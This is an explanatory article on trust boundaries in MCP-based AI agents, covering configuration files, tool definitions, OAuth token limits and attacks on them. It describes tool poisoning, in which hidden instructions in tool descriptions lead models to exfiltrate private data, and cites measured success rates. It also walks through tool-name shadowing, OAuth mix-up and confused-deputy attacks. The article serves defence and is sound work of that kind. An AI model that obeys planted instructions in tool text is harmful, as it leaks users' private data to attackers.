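# Trust boundaries and configuration reloading in tool-using AI agents

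## How an agent, its tool servers and its configuration fit together

An AI agent is a language model running inside a program that can carry out actions for it. The model only produces text, and the program treats some of that text as requests to act, such as running a database query or opening a ticket. Each action the model can request is called a tool. Many tools come from separate programs, called tool servers, which other people write and sometimes operate. Agents most often connect to these servers through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). An agent's configuration, usually one or more small text files, specifies which servers it uses, how it starts or connects to them, and which credentials and permission rules apply.

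A trust boundary is a point where data, instructions or authority pass between parties that do not control each other. An agent with tools has several, because its user did not write the tools and the tools' developers do not know what the agent will do with them. Both the configuration and the tools can change while the agent runs. A reload is the moment when the agent starts to use the changed version.

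### Host, model and tool server

The host is the application the user works in. It runs the model, keeps the conversation and forwards the model's tool calls. Anthropic's coding assistant Claude Code and the code editor Visual Studio Code are both hosts. A tool server is a program that offers tools to a host. The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* uses "server" for any such program, including one that runs on the user's own laptop.

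The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) gives the host most of the responsibility. The host decides which connections to permit, enforces security policy, handles user consent and combines what the servers supply. For each server it creates a separate client that talks only to that server. Clients are part of the host, so their actions are the host's actions. Servers, by contrast, are meant to be "extremely easy to build". The full conversation history stays with the host, and no server is meant to read all of it or look into another server.

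MCP governs the messages between host and server, but leaves host developers to decide how an application uses its model and manages the material the server returns. Two hosts can therefore follow the standard and still treat the same server quite differently. For example, one might ask the user before every call, while the other might never ask.

### A project file with two servers

Take a coding assistant that a small team uses on the software of a web shop. The assistant has to look up orders in a database and to read and write tickets in an issue tracker. The team declares a server for each in a file inside the project's code repository, so that everyone who fetches the code gets the same tools. In the format of Claude Code, which reads such a file under the name `.mcp.json`, the declaration could look like this (the names and the address are made up):

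```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "orders-db": {
      "command": "npx",
      "args": ["-y", "@example/db-server"],
      "env": { "DATABASE_URL": "${ORDERS_DB_URL}" }
    },
    "tracker": {
      "type": "http",
      "url": "https://tracker.example.com/mcp",
      "headers": { "Authorization": "Bearer ${TRACKER_TOKEN}" }
    }
  }
}
```

The first entry describes a local server, which the host launches as a subprocess on the same machine. The two exchange messages over the subprocess's standard input and output, one per line. Under the Model Context Protocol rules for this kind of connection, the host should restart the server if it exits unexpectedly, which means running the command again.

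The second entry describes a remote server, which runs as an independent process at a single web address, so nothing starts on the laptop. The Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) requires the host to send each message to that address as its own HTTP request. A remote server typically serves many hosts at once, while a local one serves only the host that started it. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), messages mean the same whether the server is local or remote. A local server runs on the developer's machine with whatever access the operating system gives it. A remote server gets only what arrives in the requests, but its operator can replace its code at any time without changing anything the team can see.

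Each field of an entry has a different function. The name, such as `orders-db` or `tracker`, becomes part of the tool names that permission rules refer to. It also determines which entries override others. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, a developer's private entry replaces the whole of a shared entry with the same name, without merging individual fields.

The `command` and `args` fields specify which program runs, in this case `npx`, which can fetch a package from the public npm registry and execute it. Anyone who can edit these fields can therefore choose what code runs on the machine of every colleague whose host accepts the file. For that reason, Claude Code asks for approval in interactive sessions before it uses servers from a shared project file. The example names a package without a version, so the publisher can release new code under that name without any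 change to the file.

`env` passes settings to the new process, in this case the database's connection string, which contains an account name and a password. That account's permissions, more than anything in the agent, determine what the server can do to the orders. In its PostgreSQL example, Anthropic recommends a read-only database user so that the model's queries cannot modify data. The database then enforces the limit regardless of what the model writes or what the server's author intended.

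`url` is the address the host sends calls to, and `type` sets the protocol to HTTP. (Claude Code treats an entry with no `type` as a local server, and skips it if it has a `url`.) `headers` holds the credential, an access token that lets its holder call a service within stated limits, and the host attaches it to its requests to the tracker. The host replaces `${...}` with a value from the developer's own environment, so the team can share the file without sharing anyone's token.

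But the file still determines where the token goes. Changing the `url` and leaving the `headers` line alone would send the same secret to a different address. Claude Code partly guards against this by treating certain well-known credential variables, including the key for Anthropic's own service, as empty when they appear in a remote server's address or headers. The guard doesn't cover a variable that the team named itself, like the one in the example.

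The file does not name any tools. The team has configured two servers, and the host can discover which tools they offer only by querying them.

### From the list of tools to the result

Suppose a developer types: why did order 1042 fail, and does anyone have a ticket open about it? By then the host has usually done some preparation. It may have sent each server a `server/discover` request, which returns the supported protocol versions and features. More to the point, it has sent each a `tools/list` request, and the servers have replied with their tool definitions. One from the database server might read:

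```json
{
  "name": "run_query",
  "description": "Run one SQL query on the orders database and return the rows",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "sql": { "type": "string" } },
    "required": ["sql"]
  },
  "annotations": { "readOnlyHint": true }
}
```

A tool definition consists of a name, a plain-language description, an input schema for the tool's arguments, and optional fields. These optional fields include annotations, which are the server's own claims about how the tool behaves. In the annotation above, the server claims that the tool is read-only, but nothing in the message proves it. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* page requires hosts to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The reply also specifies how long the host may reuse the list before asking again.

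The host then combines the definitions from all its servers into one registry and makes it available to the model. In the simplest design, it places every definition in the model's context, the text the model uses to produce its next output. Hosts with many servers can hold definitions back until they are relevant. Claude Code, for example, lets the model search for tools by default. Either way, a description written by a server's author ends up in the context of someone else's agent, and the model chooses tools largely based on that text.

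For order 1042, the model selects `run_query` and writes a query as the argument. It has no connection to the server, so its output goes to the host, which can check its permission rules or ask the developer for a confirmation, a yes or no before something takes effect. If nothing blocks the call, the host sends a `tools/call` request with the tool's name, the arguments and some metadata. The request doesn't automatically include the developer's question, but the model can copy anything from its context, including parts of the conversation, into an argument. For this reason, the maintainers advise hosts to show users the inputs before sending them.

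The database server runs the query under the account in the connection string and returns the rows. It could instead return an error, which the host should pass to the model so that the model can correct itself. It could also request more input from the user, and the host would then repeat the call with the answer attached. The host adds the result to the context, and the model continues.

The model next calls the tracker's search tool, using an error message it has just read in the database rows as the search text. The sequence is the same as before, except that the call leaves the laptop as an HTTP request with the token in its header. The call also sends text from a private database to an outside service, even though each server did only what its definition describes. The servers have no access to each other, but data from both enters the model's context, and the model can include one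 server's data in a call to the other. MCP leaves it to the host to control which data passes between them.

Each request to the tracker must be self-contained. It carries the protocol version and the host's capabilities. In the current design, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body for agent standards, it also carries the caller's identity. Because each request includes a credential, the tracker can list different tools for callers with different permissions, but it must not vary the list from one connection to the next.

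### From local processes to a stateless protocol

Anthropic announced MCP on 25 November 2024 in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024). The first working version was an addition to the Claude Desktop app, which ran the servers as processes on the user's computer (Willison, *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, 2024). The first revision of the standard had no authorization framework and left hosts and servers to agree on their own methods of authentication and authorization (Model Context Protocol, *Overview*, 2024). That was probably less of a gap than it sounds, as long as both ends ran on one machine. Each client also kept one stateful session per server in that revision, according to the description of the architecture (Model Context Protocol, 2024). The March 2025 revision added authorization based on OAuth 2.1, a general standard for delegated access, along with the current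 HTTP connection and tool annotations (Model Context Protocol, list of changes, 2025). The current revision, 2026-07-28, removed sessions and the opening handshake, the first change listed in *Key Changes* (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Operators of remote servers previously needed a shared session store and had to route a client's requests back to the same place, but an ordinary load balancer is now enough, according to the post on the release candidate (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A server that has to remember something between calls, such as the contents of a shopping basket, returns an identifier that the model passes back as an ordinary argument. The main development kits are downloaded close to half a billion times a month, according to the release post (Model Context Protocol, 2026), so older servers will be around for some time. Recent versions of Claude Code fall back to the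 earlier protocol for servers that do not support the new one.

The developer got an answer about order 1042 because the assistant accepted two servers' descriptions of themselves without checking them, and because the request to the tracker carried a valid token. It must therefore be clear what a host trusts when it connects to a server and on what grounds, what the token allows, and whether any other service could use it. While the assistant is in the middle of a task, a colleague may commit a different `command`, or the tracker's operator may publish different tools at the same address. So it must also be clear what may change while an agent is running, and who must agree before the change takes effect.

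## What an agent trusts when it connects to a tool server

Adding a server takes only one entry in a configuration file, but that entry grants the server several kinds of trust, and a server that deserves one kind may not deserve the others.

### Four things a connection can grant

A trust boundary depends on who controls each side, not on where the programs run. If the web shop's team had written its own database server, the host and the server would still be separate processes, but the same people would control both. The package in the example comes from a publisher on the npm registry whom the team has probably never met. So there is a trust boundary within the developer's own laptop, between the host and a process that the host started.

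A connection can let a server run code on the user's machine, put text before the model, receive the user's data and hold credentials. The two servers in the example get different shares of these:

| Grant | `orders-db` (local) | `tracker` (remote) |
|---|---|---|
| Running code on the user's machine | Yes, normally with the developer's own privileges | No |
| Putting text before the model | Tool definitions, query results, errors | Tool definitions, ticket text, errors |
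| Receiving the user's data | Call arguments, the orders, and any file the process can read | Call arguments |
| Holding credentials | The database connection string, plus any others the process can find on the machine | The tracker token |

For a local server, the right to run code largely includes the other three. According to the security company Praetorian, a malicious local server can execute arbitrary code with the user's privileges, copy files and credentials, install malware and poison the AI's responses. The read-only database account from the example protects the orders from such a server, but protecting the rest of the laptop requires restricting the process itself, for example with a sandbox.

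People grant this right rather casually. *Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) surveyed 127 installation guides for Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers and found that 73% told readers to run a package straight from a GitHub address without checking its integrity. Some hosts have made this even easier with "one-click" installation, which an MCP proposal on local servers describes as running the embedded command without showing it to the user.

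The tracker gets much less, but the text it returns goes to a model that can also use the local tools.

The host usually accepts either server because somebody added it to the configuration. For the tracker, TLS, the encryption behind `https` addresses, shows that the host has reached the named address, and OAuth can show that the developer may use the service. Neither shows whether the developer's organization has approved the server as a source of tools, or what sensitivity of data it is approved for. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) proposes a signed statement to fill that gap, and notes that public MCP servers don't currently publish such statements.

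### Why the model may obey a tool definition

A tool server can put text in the model's context through its tool definitions. This access is easy to underrate because a tool definition looks like documentation. A programmer who reads odd instructions in a manual can wonder who wrote them, but a language model receives the definition in the same context as the user's request, and developers have trained it to follow instructions it finds there.

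An agent needs to follow some of the instructions in tool descriptions. A well-written description may tell the model to use another tool for text files, or to list the tables before writing a query, and an agent that ignored such advice would work badly. The host therefore cannot simply tell the model to disregard all instructions in tool definitions. The format does not help to separate good advice from bad, because descriptions are free text and, as Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) point out in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, MCP sets no limit on their length or content. The model receives the descriptions of individual arguments in the input schema in the same way.

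Tool poisoning exploits this by hiding instructions to the model in a tool definition. The security company Invariant Labs described the attack under that name in April 2025. Suppose the web shop's developer adds a third server, a remote currency converter, to handle foreign orders. Its publisher has written an ordinary description of the converter but added an unrelated rule that the model must include some private data with every new ticket. The publisher also gives a harmless-sounding reason for the rule.

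When the host connects, the poisoned definition enters the model's context along with the legitimate ones but has no effect yet. Later, the developer asks the assistant to open a ticket about order 1042, without mentioning money. The model treats the rule in its context as part of the procedure for opening tickets and writes a call to the tracker that includes the private data. The host then receives a call to a tool that the developer knows and may have allowed in advance.

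The converter never ran, so a permission rule that blocks the new tool offers little protection. The harm comes through an older tool that already has permission. In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) identify three parts of an effective poisoned description: a condition that triggers the rule, the harmful action and a plausible justification. The trigger matters a great deal. When they took attack texts written for tool results, which contained only an action, and moved them into tool definitions, the success rate against Qwen3-8b fell to 0.1%. Descriptions written for tool definitions reached 41.8% on the same model.

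Poisoning adds almost nothing to what a malicious, unsandboxed local server can already do. The publisher of `@example/db-server` doesn't need to persuade a model to read a file when the package can read it directly. But the tracker and the converter run elsewhere, and their operators have no access to the laptop. The model does have access, and a poisoned definition is a way for the operators to use it. A sandboxed local server could gain access in the same way.

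### How often poisoning works

Wang and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of attacks that use poisoned tool definitions. They collected 45 live MCP servers with 353 genuine tools, and used language models to draft 1,348 test cases, which people checked and corrected. Each case pairs an ordinary request with one poisoned tool definition. The researchers put that definition into the model's instructions beside the server's genuine tools, submitted the request and recorded which tool the model tried to call. They counted an attack as successful only if the model chose a genuine tool to carry out the harmful action.

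Across 20 model settings, which included some models tested with reasoning both on and off, the attacks' average success rate was 36.5%. OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest rate, 72.8%, and Qwen3-14b without reasoning had the lowest, 5.1%. Poisoned rules that altered one argument of a call the user wanted, such as the recipient of an email, worked better (46.7%) than those that made the model call an unrelated tool. Models rarely refused outright. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so most often, in under 3% of cases. Most failures occurred because the model ignored the rule, but in 18.9% of them the model called the poisoned tool itself. Wang and colleagues didn't count these calls as successes, although in real use they would have gone to the attacker's server.

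One study concluded that more capable models are often more vulnerable because the attack exploits their ability to follow instructions. The evidence is strong for reasoning and weaker for size. Switching on reasoning raised the attack's success rate against Qwen3-8b from 14.0% to 41.8%, and raised it for every other Qwen3 model tested. But with reasoning on, the 14-billion-parameter model was less vulnerable than the 8-billion one, and the largest model was less vulnerable than the 32-billion one.

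None of those models is current. Shaikh and Montaruli, researchers at the software company Dynatrace, ran a larger test on newer models from 22 to 24 July 2026. They combined 18 models with 45 attack scenarios and 12 frameworks, the software libraries developers use to build hosts (direct use of OpenAI's interface counted as one). Each run had an honest server with file and web tools, a malicious server, and a secret planted in a working folder. A separate listening server recorded any data that arrived, so they could check whether a call had gone out. Wang and colleagues had recorded only the actions the model proposed.

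Poisoning succeeded in 22.9% of the runs that gave a result. The rate for individual models ran from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro:

| Model | Success rate of the attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

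"Success" here covers several degrees of harm. In 742 runs, about 8% of those with a result, the listening server received a request, and in 255 of those runs it received the secret. Most of the other successes were calls to a tool on the malicious server, which in this test was a dummy that forwarded nothing. A real attacker would have received whatever those calls contained, so the 8% is probably too low as a measure of harm and the 22.9% somewhat too high.

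The two studies' results do not show an improvement in models' safety. Wang and colleagues measured 70.9% for DeepSeek-R1 and Shaikh and Montaruli measured 3.6%, but the same model is unlikely to have become safer over time. The studies used different attack texts and surrounding software. Shaikh and Montaruli also did not measure how often each model completes the same tasks without any poisoning, so a model could look resistant only because it seldom managed to call the right tools in their set-up.

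Comparisons within the July test are safer. Attack success rates stayed below 2% for the newer Claude models, compared with 12.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 14.5% for Sonnet 4.5. Claude Opus 4.8 explicitly refused 223 times and cited the poisoned description, which is better evidence of real resistance than a low attack success rate alone. The rates for Mistral's models rose from one generation to the next. In four of the ten runs where Claude Sonnet 5 failed, it correctly described the text as an attack but still made the harmful call.

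So some developers have made their models much harder to fool, at least with known kinds of attack. Shaikh and Montaruli built their scenarios from published techniques, which may have been in the models' training data. *MCP-ITP* (2026) describes a program that rewrites a poisoned description repeatedly until it works. Only 14.9% of the fixed descriptions in MCPTox worked on GPT-3.5-turbo, but at least 84% of the optimized ones did. The more capable Qwen3 models were again more vulnerable, mainly because they ignored the poisoned text less often.

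Results are also mixed for WebMCP, a related protocol for agents in the browser. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) compares two generations of models. In one test of misleading descriptions, Claude Opus 4.6 called the malicious tool in 38% of cases, compared with 75% for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In another, Opus 4.6 did worse, at 50% compared with 30% for Sonnet. When an attack relied only on the tool being present, nearly every model of either generation called it.

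The frameworks provided almost no protection. Shaikh and Montaruli read the code of all twelve configurations and found none that checked descriptions before passing them to the model. Nine of the twelve had overall rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. AG2 did far better, at 4.6%, but only because its way of executing calls rarely completed the outgoing call. Shaikh and Montaruli also wrote a simple scanner that flags commands, encoded text and unusual length in descriptions. It caught 20 of the 45 scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions, mostly because these legitimately told the model to use another tool. Such a scanner takes little effort and is worth having, but a host that relied on it alone would have let through more than half of the attacks.

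When Shaikh and Montaruli reported their findings, the vendors said that the check belonged elsewhere. LangChain's maintainers said that their library was "not the appropriate place for any sort of validation". Microsoft, which develops the AutoGen framework, replied that an attacker would already have to control the server, and that the documentation describes MCP servers as trusted. deepset, the company behind the Haystack framework, expects users to vet servers as they would any outside service. Shaikh and Montaruli call this an accountability vacuum. The vendors have a point, because a general library cannot know which publishers a team has reason to trust. But their answer makes security depend almost entirely on the decision to add a server, and whoever makes that decision should know this.

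### What an untrusted annotation is for

A server can also describe its tools in a form that software can read without a model. Its annotations can include four yes-or-no hints. The host is to assume the worst where a hint is missing:

| Hint | What "true" claims | Assumed if missing |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | false |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something, and not only add to it | true |
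| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call is safe | false |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside parties or systems | true |

A host could use these annotations to decide when to ask for confirmation, but they come from the same server whose behaviour is in doubt. According to a post by the Model Context Protocol (MCP) maintainers on the history of annotations, Justin Spahr-Summers, a co-creator of MCP, raised this problem during the original review. He agreed that the information would be very useful if a host could trust it, but wondered what a host should do with it otherwise. Basil Hosmer went further and argued that hosts should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, including the display title.

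The maintainers compromised on the current rule, which is to distrust annotations by default. They called each annotation a hint and let each host decide how much weight to give it. Shaikh and Montaruli note that MCP has no comparable mandatory rule for descriptions, which is odd because the model relies far more on descriptions than on annotations.

The defaults make Hosmer's position stronger than it may first appear. Any hint that differs from its default makes the tool look safer, by marking it as read-only, non-destructive, safe to repeat, or limited to a closed system. A host that follows the defaults therefore learns something new only from a hint that would justify less caution, and it has no reason to trust such a hint from an unknown server. A hint that calls for caution would be safe to trust, but it only repeats what the host should already assume.

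What the compromise saves is the case where the server is trusted. A company that runs its own servers behind a login can let `readOnlyHint` decide which calls skip the confirmation. It can also use the hints as one input to stricter rules, for example that no tool reaching outside the company may run once the agent has accessed private data. The maintainers admit that few hosts draw such distinctions, and that most take the installation of a server as the sign that the user trusts it. (How far hosts honour the hints at all is a question about confirmations, and comes up later.)

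A hint can be wrong even when the server's author wrote it in good faith. The database server in the example marks `run_query` as read-only, but the tool accepts any SQL. The hint is therefore true only if the database account in the connection string can't write, and the author has never seen that account. If a colleague replaces the read-only account with one that can write, the tool can change data but is still marked read-only.

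The maintainers answered Spahr-Summers's question by saying that hints can inform a decision but cannot enforce one. Guaranteeing that a tool cannot send data out requires network controls or a sandbox. Attackers can also hide instructions in annotations, which succeeded in 24.3% of runs in the July 2026 test, not far below the rate for poisoned descriptions. A host gains little by showing annotations to the model, so it should probably use them only in its own permission logic.

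Several proposals would extend the vocabulary of tool annotations. One, from engineers at GitHub and OpenAI, would mark how sensitive and how trustworthy data is. In spring 2026, the Model Context Protocol interest group for annotations was still asking whether tool results should also carry annotations, and whether annotations should be able to change between calls. Both ideas respond to a weakness of the current hints, which describe each tool in isolation.

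### Why risk depends on the combination of servers

The risk of giving an agent a tool that searches email depends on what else the agent can do. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. Even if no server is malicious, someone who controls a piece of the untrusted content can write instructions into it, and the model may then fetch the private data and send it out.

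The web shop's assistant already has all three. The orders are private data. If customers can file tickets, the tracker contains text that strangers wrote, and if the assistant can comment on those tickets, strangers can read what it writes. A customer could file a ticket asking for details of other people's orders. The assistant finds the ticket while looking into order 1042, queries the database and posts the rows as a comment. The database server has answered a valid query and the tracker has stored a valid comment, so a review of either server alone would have found nothing wrong.

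Like the tracker, `orders-db` supplies untrusted text, because the names, addresses and delivery notes that customers type into the shop end up in the database. It also supplies private data, and lacks only a way to send that data out. The hints don't establish which tools can do so. The tracker's search tool changes nothing, so its author can truthfully mark it as read-only, but it still sends the search text from the laptop to the tracker's operator.

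The maintainers therefore treat risk as a property of the session. Here, a session means one run of an agent with one context, in which text from every connected server accumulates. MCP itself no longer has sessions. The maintainers' post cites a demonstration that combined a calendar server, a malicious event description and a tool for running code on the local machine. Users often create such combinations without noticing, because they add each server separately and for a good reason.

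After the assistant has read a customer's ticket, the host could treat the session as tainted and ask before any call that could send data outside. A reader of Willison's newsletter proposed roughly this rule, along with labels to tell the host which tools read private data, see untrusted content or can send data out. Labels from an untrusted server would have the same problem as annotations. The team could avoid this by writing the labels itself, since it knows that strangers can file tickets and the server's author may not know that.

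Servers can also interfere with each other through names. MCP calls for unique tool names only within each server, so two servers may both offer a tool called `search`. A malicious server could use this to take the name of a genuine tool and receive its calls. The Model Context Protocol rules for tools advise hosts to distinguish such tools, for instance with a prefix, and warn against relying on the name a server reports for itself. In the July 2026 test, 14 of the 45 scenarios reused a genuine tool's name. The framework Pydantic AI rejects duplicate names when it registers tools, and this alone brought its overall rate down to 16.6%.

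Maloyan and Namiot gave an attacker control of one server and varied the total number connected. Attacks succeeded in 47.8% of cases with one server, 58.4% with two, 67.1% with three and 78.3% with five. The tests used an early version of MCP and three models from 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B), so the rates themselves are weak evidence about present-day agents. The increase with more servers is more likely to have lasted, because each honest server adds tools that a compromised one can misuse through the model.

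The same study measured how restricting data flow between servers affects attacks and task completion. When data could flow freely, 61.3% of attacks across servers succeeded and the agents completed 94.2% of their tasks. Telling the model never to pass data between servers without confirmation lowered the attack success rate only to 47.2%. When the software required the user's consent for each such flow, the rate fell to 31.7% and task completion to 87.4%. These figures assume that users read what they approve. A complete ban reduced the attack success rate to 8.7%, but the agents completed only 61.8% of their tasks. Under such a ban, the assistant could not have taken the error message from order 1042 and searched the tracker for it.

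## How access tokens are bound and limited

The host can no longer control a request once it has left the laptop. The access token the request carries largely determines what it can do at the tracker. The tracker uses a bearer token, which works for anyone who presents it. The tracker cannot distinguish between requests from the developer, a misled model and a thief, so the token's limits must be set before anyone uses it.

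### Issuer, audience, scope and lifetime

Four separate limits apply to a token:

- The issuer is the authorization server that created the token. An authorization server logs users in, asks for their consent and hands out tokens. A tool server should accept only tokens from an authorization server it has chosen.
- The audience is the service the token is for, and the only one that should accept it.
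- The scope is the set of actions the token permits, such as reading tickets.
- The lifetime is the period after which the token stops working.

A thief with a copy of the token can use it only until it expires, and only at the service it was issued for. Neither limit does much to restrict an agent misled by a malicious ticket, because the agent calls the right service and the host can fetch a new token when the old one expires. Of the four limits, only scope restricts both the thief and the misled agent.

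MCP makes authorization optional, and its rules on tokens apply only to servers reached over HTTP. Local servers should take their credentials from the environment instead, as `orders-db` does. Its connection string has no OAuth audience or scope, so the database account's permissions limit what the server can do. The password works until somebody changes it, or until it expires if the team has set an expiry date in the database.

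### How the host gets a token for the tracker

The example file puts a ready-made token into the `headers` line. Suppose the team deletes that line and has the host log in through OAuth, following the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026). In OAuth's terms, the tracker is then the resource server and the host is the client. A separate authorization server, here at the made-up address `login.example.com`, issues the tokens.

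The host first sends a request without a token. The tracker refuses it and returns this:

```http
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer
  resource_metadata="https://tracker.example.com/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource/mcp",
  scope="tickets:read"
```

`scope` lists the permissions the request needs. `resource_metadata` is the address of a document that lists the tracker's authorization servers. The host fetches the document, picks an authorization server and fetches that server's metadata, which contains its login address, token address and issuer identifier. The host stores the issuer identifier for a later check.

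All these addresses come from the tracker or from servers it pointed to, and the host follows them before it has any reason to trust them. A malicious tool server could supply the address of a machine inside the company's network and make the host send requests there. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* therefore advises hosts to require HTTPS and block private network addresses. Hosts must also reject login addresses that aren't ordinary web addresses, and must not open any login address through a command shell, which could execute part of a crafted address.

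Next, the host needs a client ID, by which the authorization server recognizes the application. If the two have no earlier relationship, the Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) recommends a client ID metadata document. The host's developer publishes a short file with the application's name and return addresses, and the web address of that file serves as the ID. The host then opens the developer's browser at the login address (shown here with line breaks and without encoding):

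```text
https://login.example.com/authorize
  ?response_type=code
  &client_id=https://host.example.org/client.json
  &redirect_uri=http://127.0.0.1:3000/callback
  &scope=tickets:read
  &resource=https://tracker.example.com/mcp
  &code_challenge=...
  &code_challenge_method=S256
```

The `resource` parameter is a resource indicator, defined in the internet standard RFC 8707, that identifies the tracker as the service the token is for. The `code_challenge` parameter is part of PKCE, a safeguard against stolen login codes. It contains a hash of a random secret that the host has generated. The host does not send the secret itself at this stage.

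The developer logs in and approves the request. The authorization server sends the browser back to the host with a one-time code and its own issuer identifier, which is in a parameter called `iss`. The host compares `iss` with the identifier it stored, as RFC 9207 requires. If they match, the host sends the code, the PKCE secret and the `resource` value to the token address and receives an access token. It may also receive a refresh token, which it can exchange for new access tokens without another login.

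From then on, the host puts the access token in the header of every request. It must not put the token in the query part of the address, since addresses tend to end up in logs. Each limit now has a place where somebody sets it and a place where somebody checks it:

| Limit | Who sets it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The authorization server, which identifies itself in its metadata | The host, before it redeems the code; the tracker, when it validates the token |
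| Audience | The host, through `resource`, and the authorization server, which binds the token to that value | The tracker, on every request |
| Scope | The host requests it, the user approves it and the authorization server grants it | The tracker, on every request |
| Lifetime | The authorization server | The tracker, which answers an expired token with status 401 |

The host must always send `resource`, but the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) notes that this binds the token to its audience only if the authorization server supports it. The tracker must still reject any token that it cannot confirm was meant for it.

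Authorization servers should issue short-lived access tokens, but MCP sets no maximum lifetime. For applications that cannot keep their own credentials secret, such as most desktop programs, authorization servers must also rotate refresh tokens, issuing a new one at each use and canceling the old one. If a thief copies a refresh token and both the thief and the host try to use it, the second attempt fails and reveals the theft.

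A valid token also identifies the caller, and the tracker should not use anything else in the request for that purpose. If a stateless server accepted the shopping-basket identifier it returns to the model as proof of identity, someone who guessed another user's identifier could open that user's basket. The Model Context Protocol guidance advises servers to tie each identifier to the user in the verified token.

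### Why the host checks the issuer

An ordinary web application may deal with one or two authorization servers, but a host may deal with a dozen, because every remote tool server can have its own. The host may first learn of an authorization server when it connects to the tool server. Tigera's *MCP's Auth Hardening* points out that an attacker can exploit this without breaking any cryptography if the host attributes a response to the wrong server.

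Suppose the publisher of the currency converter also runs an authorization server, and the developer starts to log in to the converter. The publisher's server redirects the browser to the tracker's authorization server, where the developer approves a request that shows the host's familiar name. The tracker's authorization server returns a code to the host, which treats it as part of the converter login and sends it to the publisher. The publisher can then exchange the code for a token to the tracker.

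This is a mix-up attack. PKCE alone doesn't prevent it, because the host sends the PKCE secret to the publisher along with the code. Resource indicators don't prevent it either if the publisher's server handles the request first and can change it. The `iss` check does prevent it, because the host has stored the converter's issuer but the returned `iss` identifies the tracker's, so the host stops before sending the code anywhere.

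*Recommend Issuer (iss) Parameter in MCP Auth Responses* (Lauber, 2026) proposed the check in March, and the Model Context Protocol maintainers adopted it in the July revision. Hosts must compare `iss` character by character whenever it is present, so even an extra trailing slash counts as a mismatch. However, authorization servers are only advised to send it. If a server has announced in its metadata that it sends `iss` and the value is missing, the host must reject the response. If the server has not announced this and omits `iss`, the host proceeds, and the attack still works. The maintainers expect to make `iss` mandatory for authorization servers in a later revision.

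The July revision also protects the client ID and any secret that the host uses to identify itself to an authorization server. If the tracker's metadata changes to point to a different authorization server, the operator may have changed login providers, or somebody may have tampered with the metadata. In either case, the host must not send its old credentials to the new server. It must register again, and if a person set up the old credentials by hand, it should show an error. Client ID metadata documents are exempt because the ID is a public web address and contains no secret.

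Many hosts receive their login codes at an address on the user's own machine, and the metadata document cannot prove which local program is listening there. A malicious program could present a well-known host's ID and wait for the code, while the user sees the genuine host's name on the consent page. Authorization servers must therefore display the return address clearly, although a user who sees `localhost` learns little about which program will receive the code.

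The main rules came in over three revisions:

| Rule | MCP revision |
|---|---|
| OAuth 2.1 as the basis for authorization | 2025-03-26 |
| Hosts must send `resource` in both the login and the token request | 2025-06-18 |
| Hosts must check `iss` when it is present | 2026-07-28 |
| Hosts must not reuse client credentials with a different authorization server | 2026-07-28 |
| Dynamic client registration deprecated in favour of metadata documents | 2026-07-28 |

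Dynamic client registration, which lets a host obtain a new client ID automatically, remains available for older authorization servers. Authorization was optional in the June and November 2025 revisions and still is, so a host can comply with the current standard and still connect to a tool server that requires no token.

### Why a server must not pass a token on

Tool servers often stand in front of another service. The tracker's tool server, for example, may fetch its tickets from the same company's older programming interface, or API. The easiest way to build such a server is to have it forward to the API whatever token the host sends. MCP forbids this practice, which is called token passthrough.

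The practice involves two mistakes. The server accepts a token without checking that the token names the server as its audience, so a token for some other service would also work. It then passes the token to the API, which may treat it as already validated by the server. Someone who has stolen a token for the API can then use the tool server as a relay to extract data. The API's logs may also attribute the calls to the wrong party, which makes the theft harder to investigate.

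According to the Model Context Protocol guidance, a tool server may later need its own controls, such as a limit on the number of requests, and these are easier to add if the server has had its own tokens from the start. This applies even to a server that adds nothing of its own and so may have nothing for a separate token to protect at first.

A server must accept only tokens issued for it. If the server needs to call an API, it becomes an OAuth client of that API and gets a second token from the API's authorization server. It never shares the second token with the host or sends the first token to the API.

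### The confused deputy

A server with its own access to another service can use that access for the wrong person. Security researchers call such a program a confused deputy. In MCP, the problem arises with proxy servers, which connect many hosts to one outside service and use a single client ID for all of them.

Take a proxy that gives agents access to a company's document store. The attack needs four conditions at once. The proxy uses one fixed client ID with the store, and it lets new hosts register themselves. The store's authorization server remembers consent in a browser cookie. And the proxy doesn't ask for consent of its own. The attack then runs as follows:

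1. The developer connects through a genuine host. The proxy sends the browser to the store's authorization server, the developer approves, and the server sets a cookie that records consent for the proxy's client ID.
2. An attacker registers a new host application with the proxy and gives a return address that the attacker controls.
3. The attacker gets the developer to click a link that starts a login for this new application.
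4. The store's authorization server receives the same client ID as before, finds the cookie and skips the consent page. It sends a code to the proxy.
5. The proxy exchanges the code for a token to the store. It then creates a code of its own and sends it to the registered return address, which belongs to the attacker.
6. The attacker exchanges the proxy's code for a token and can use the proxy as if they were the developer.

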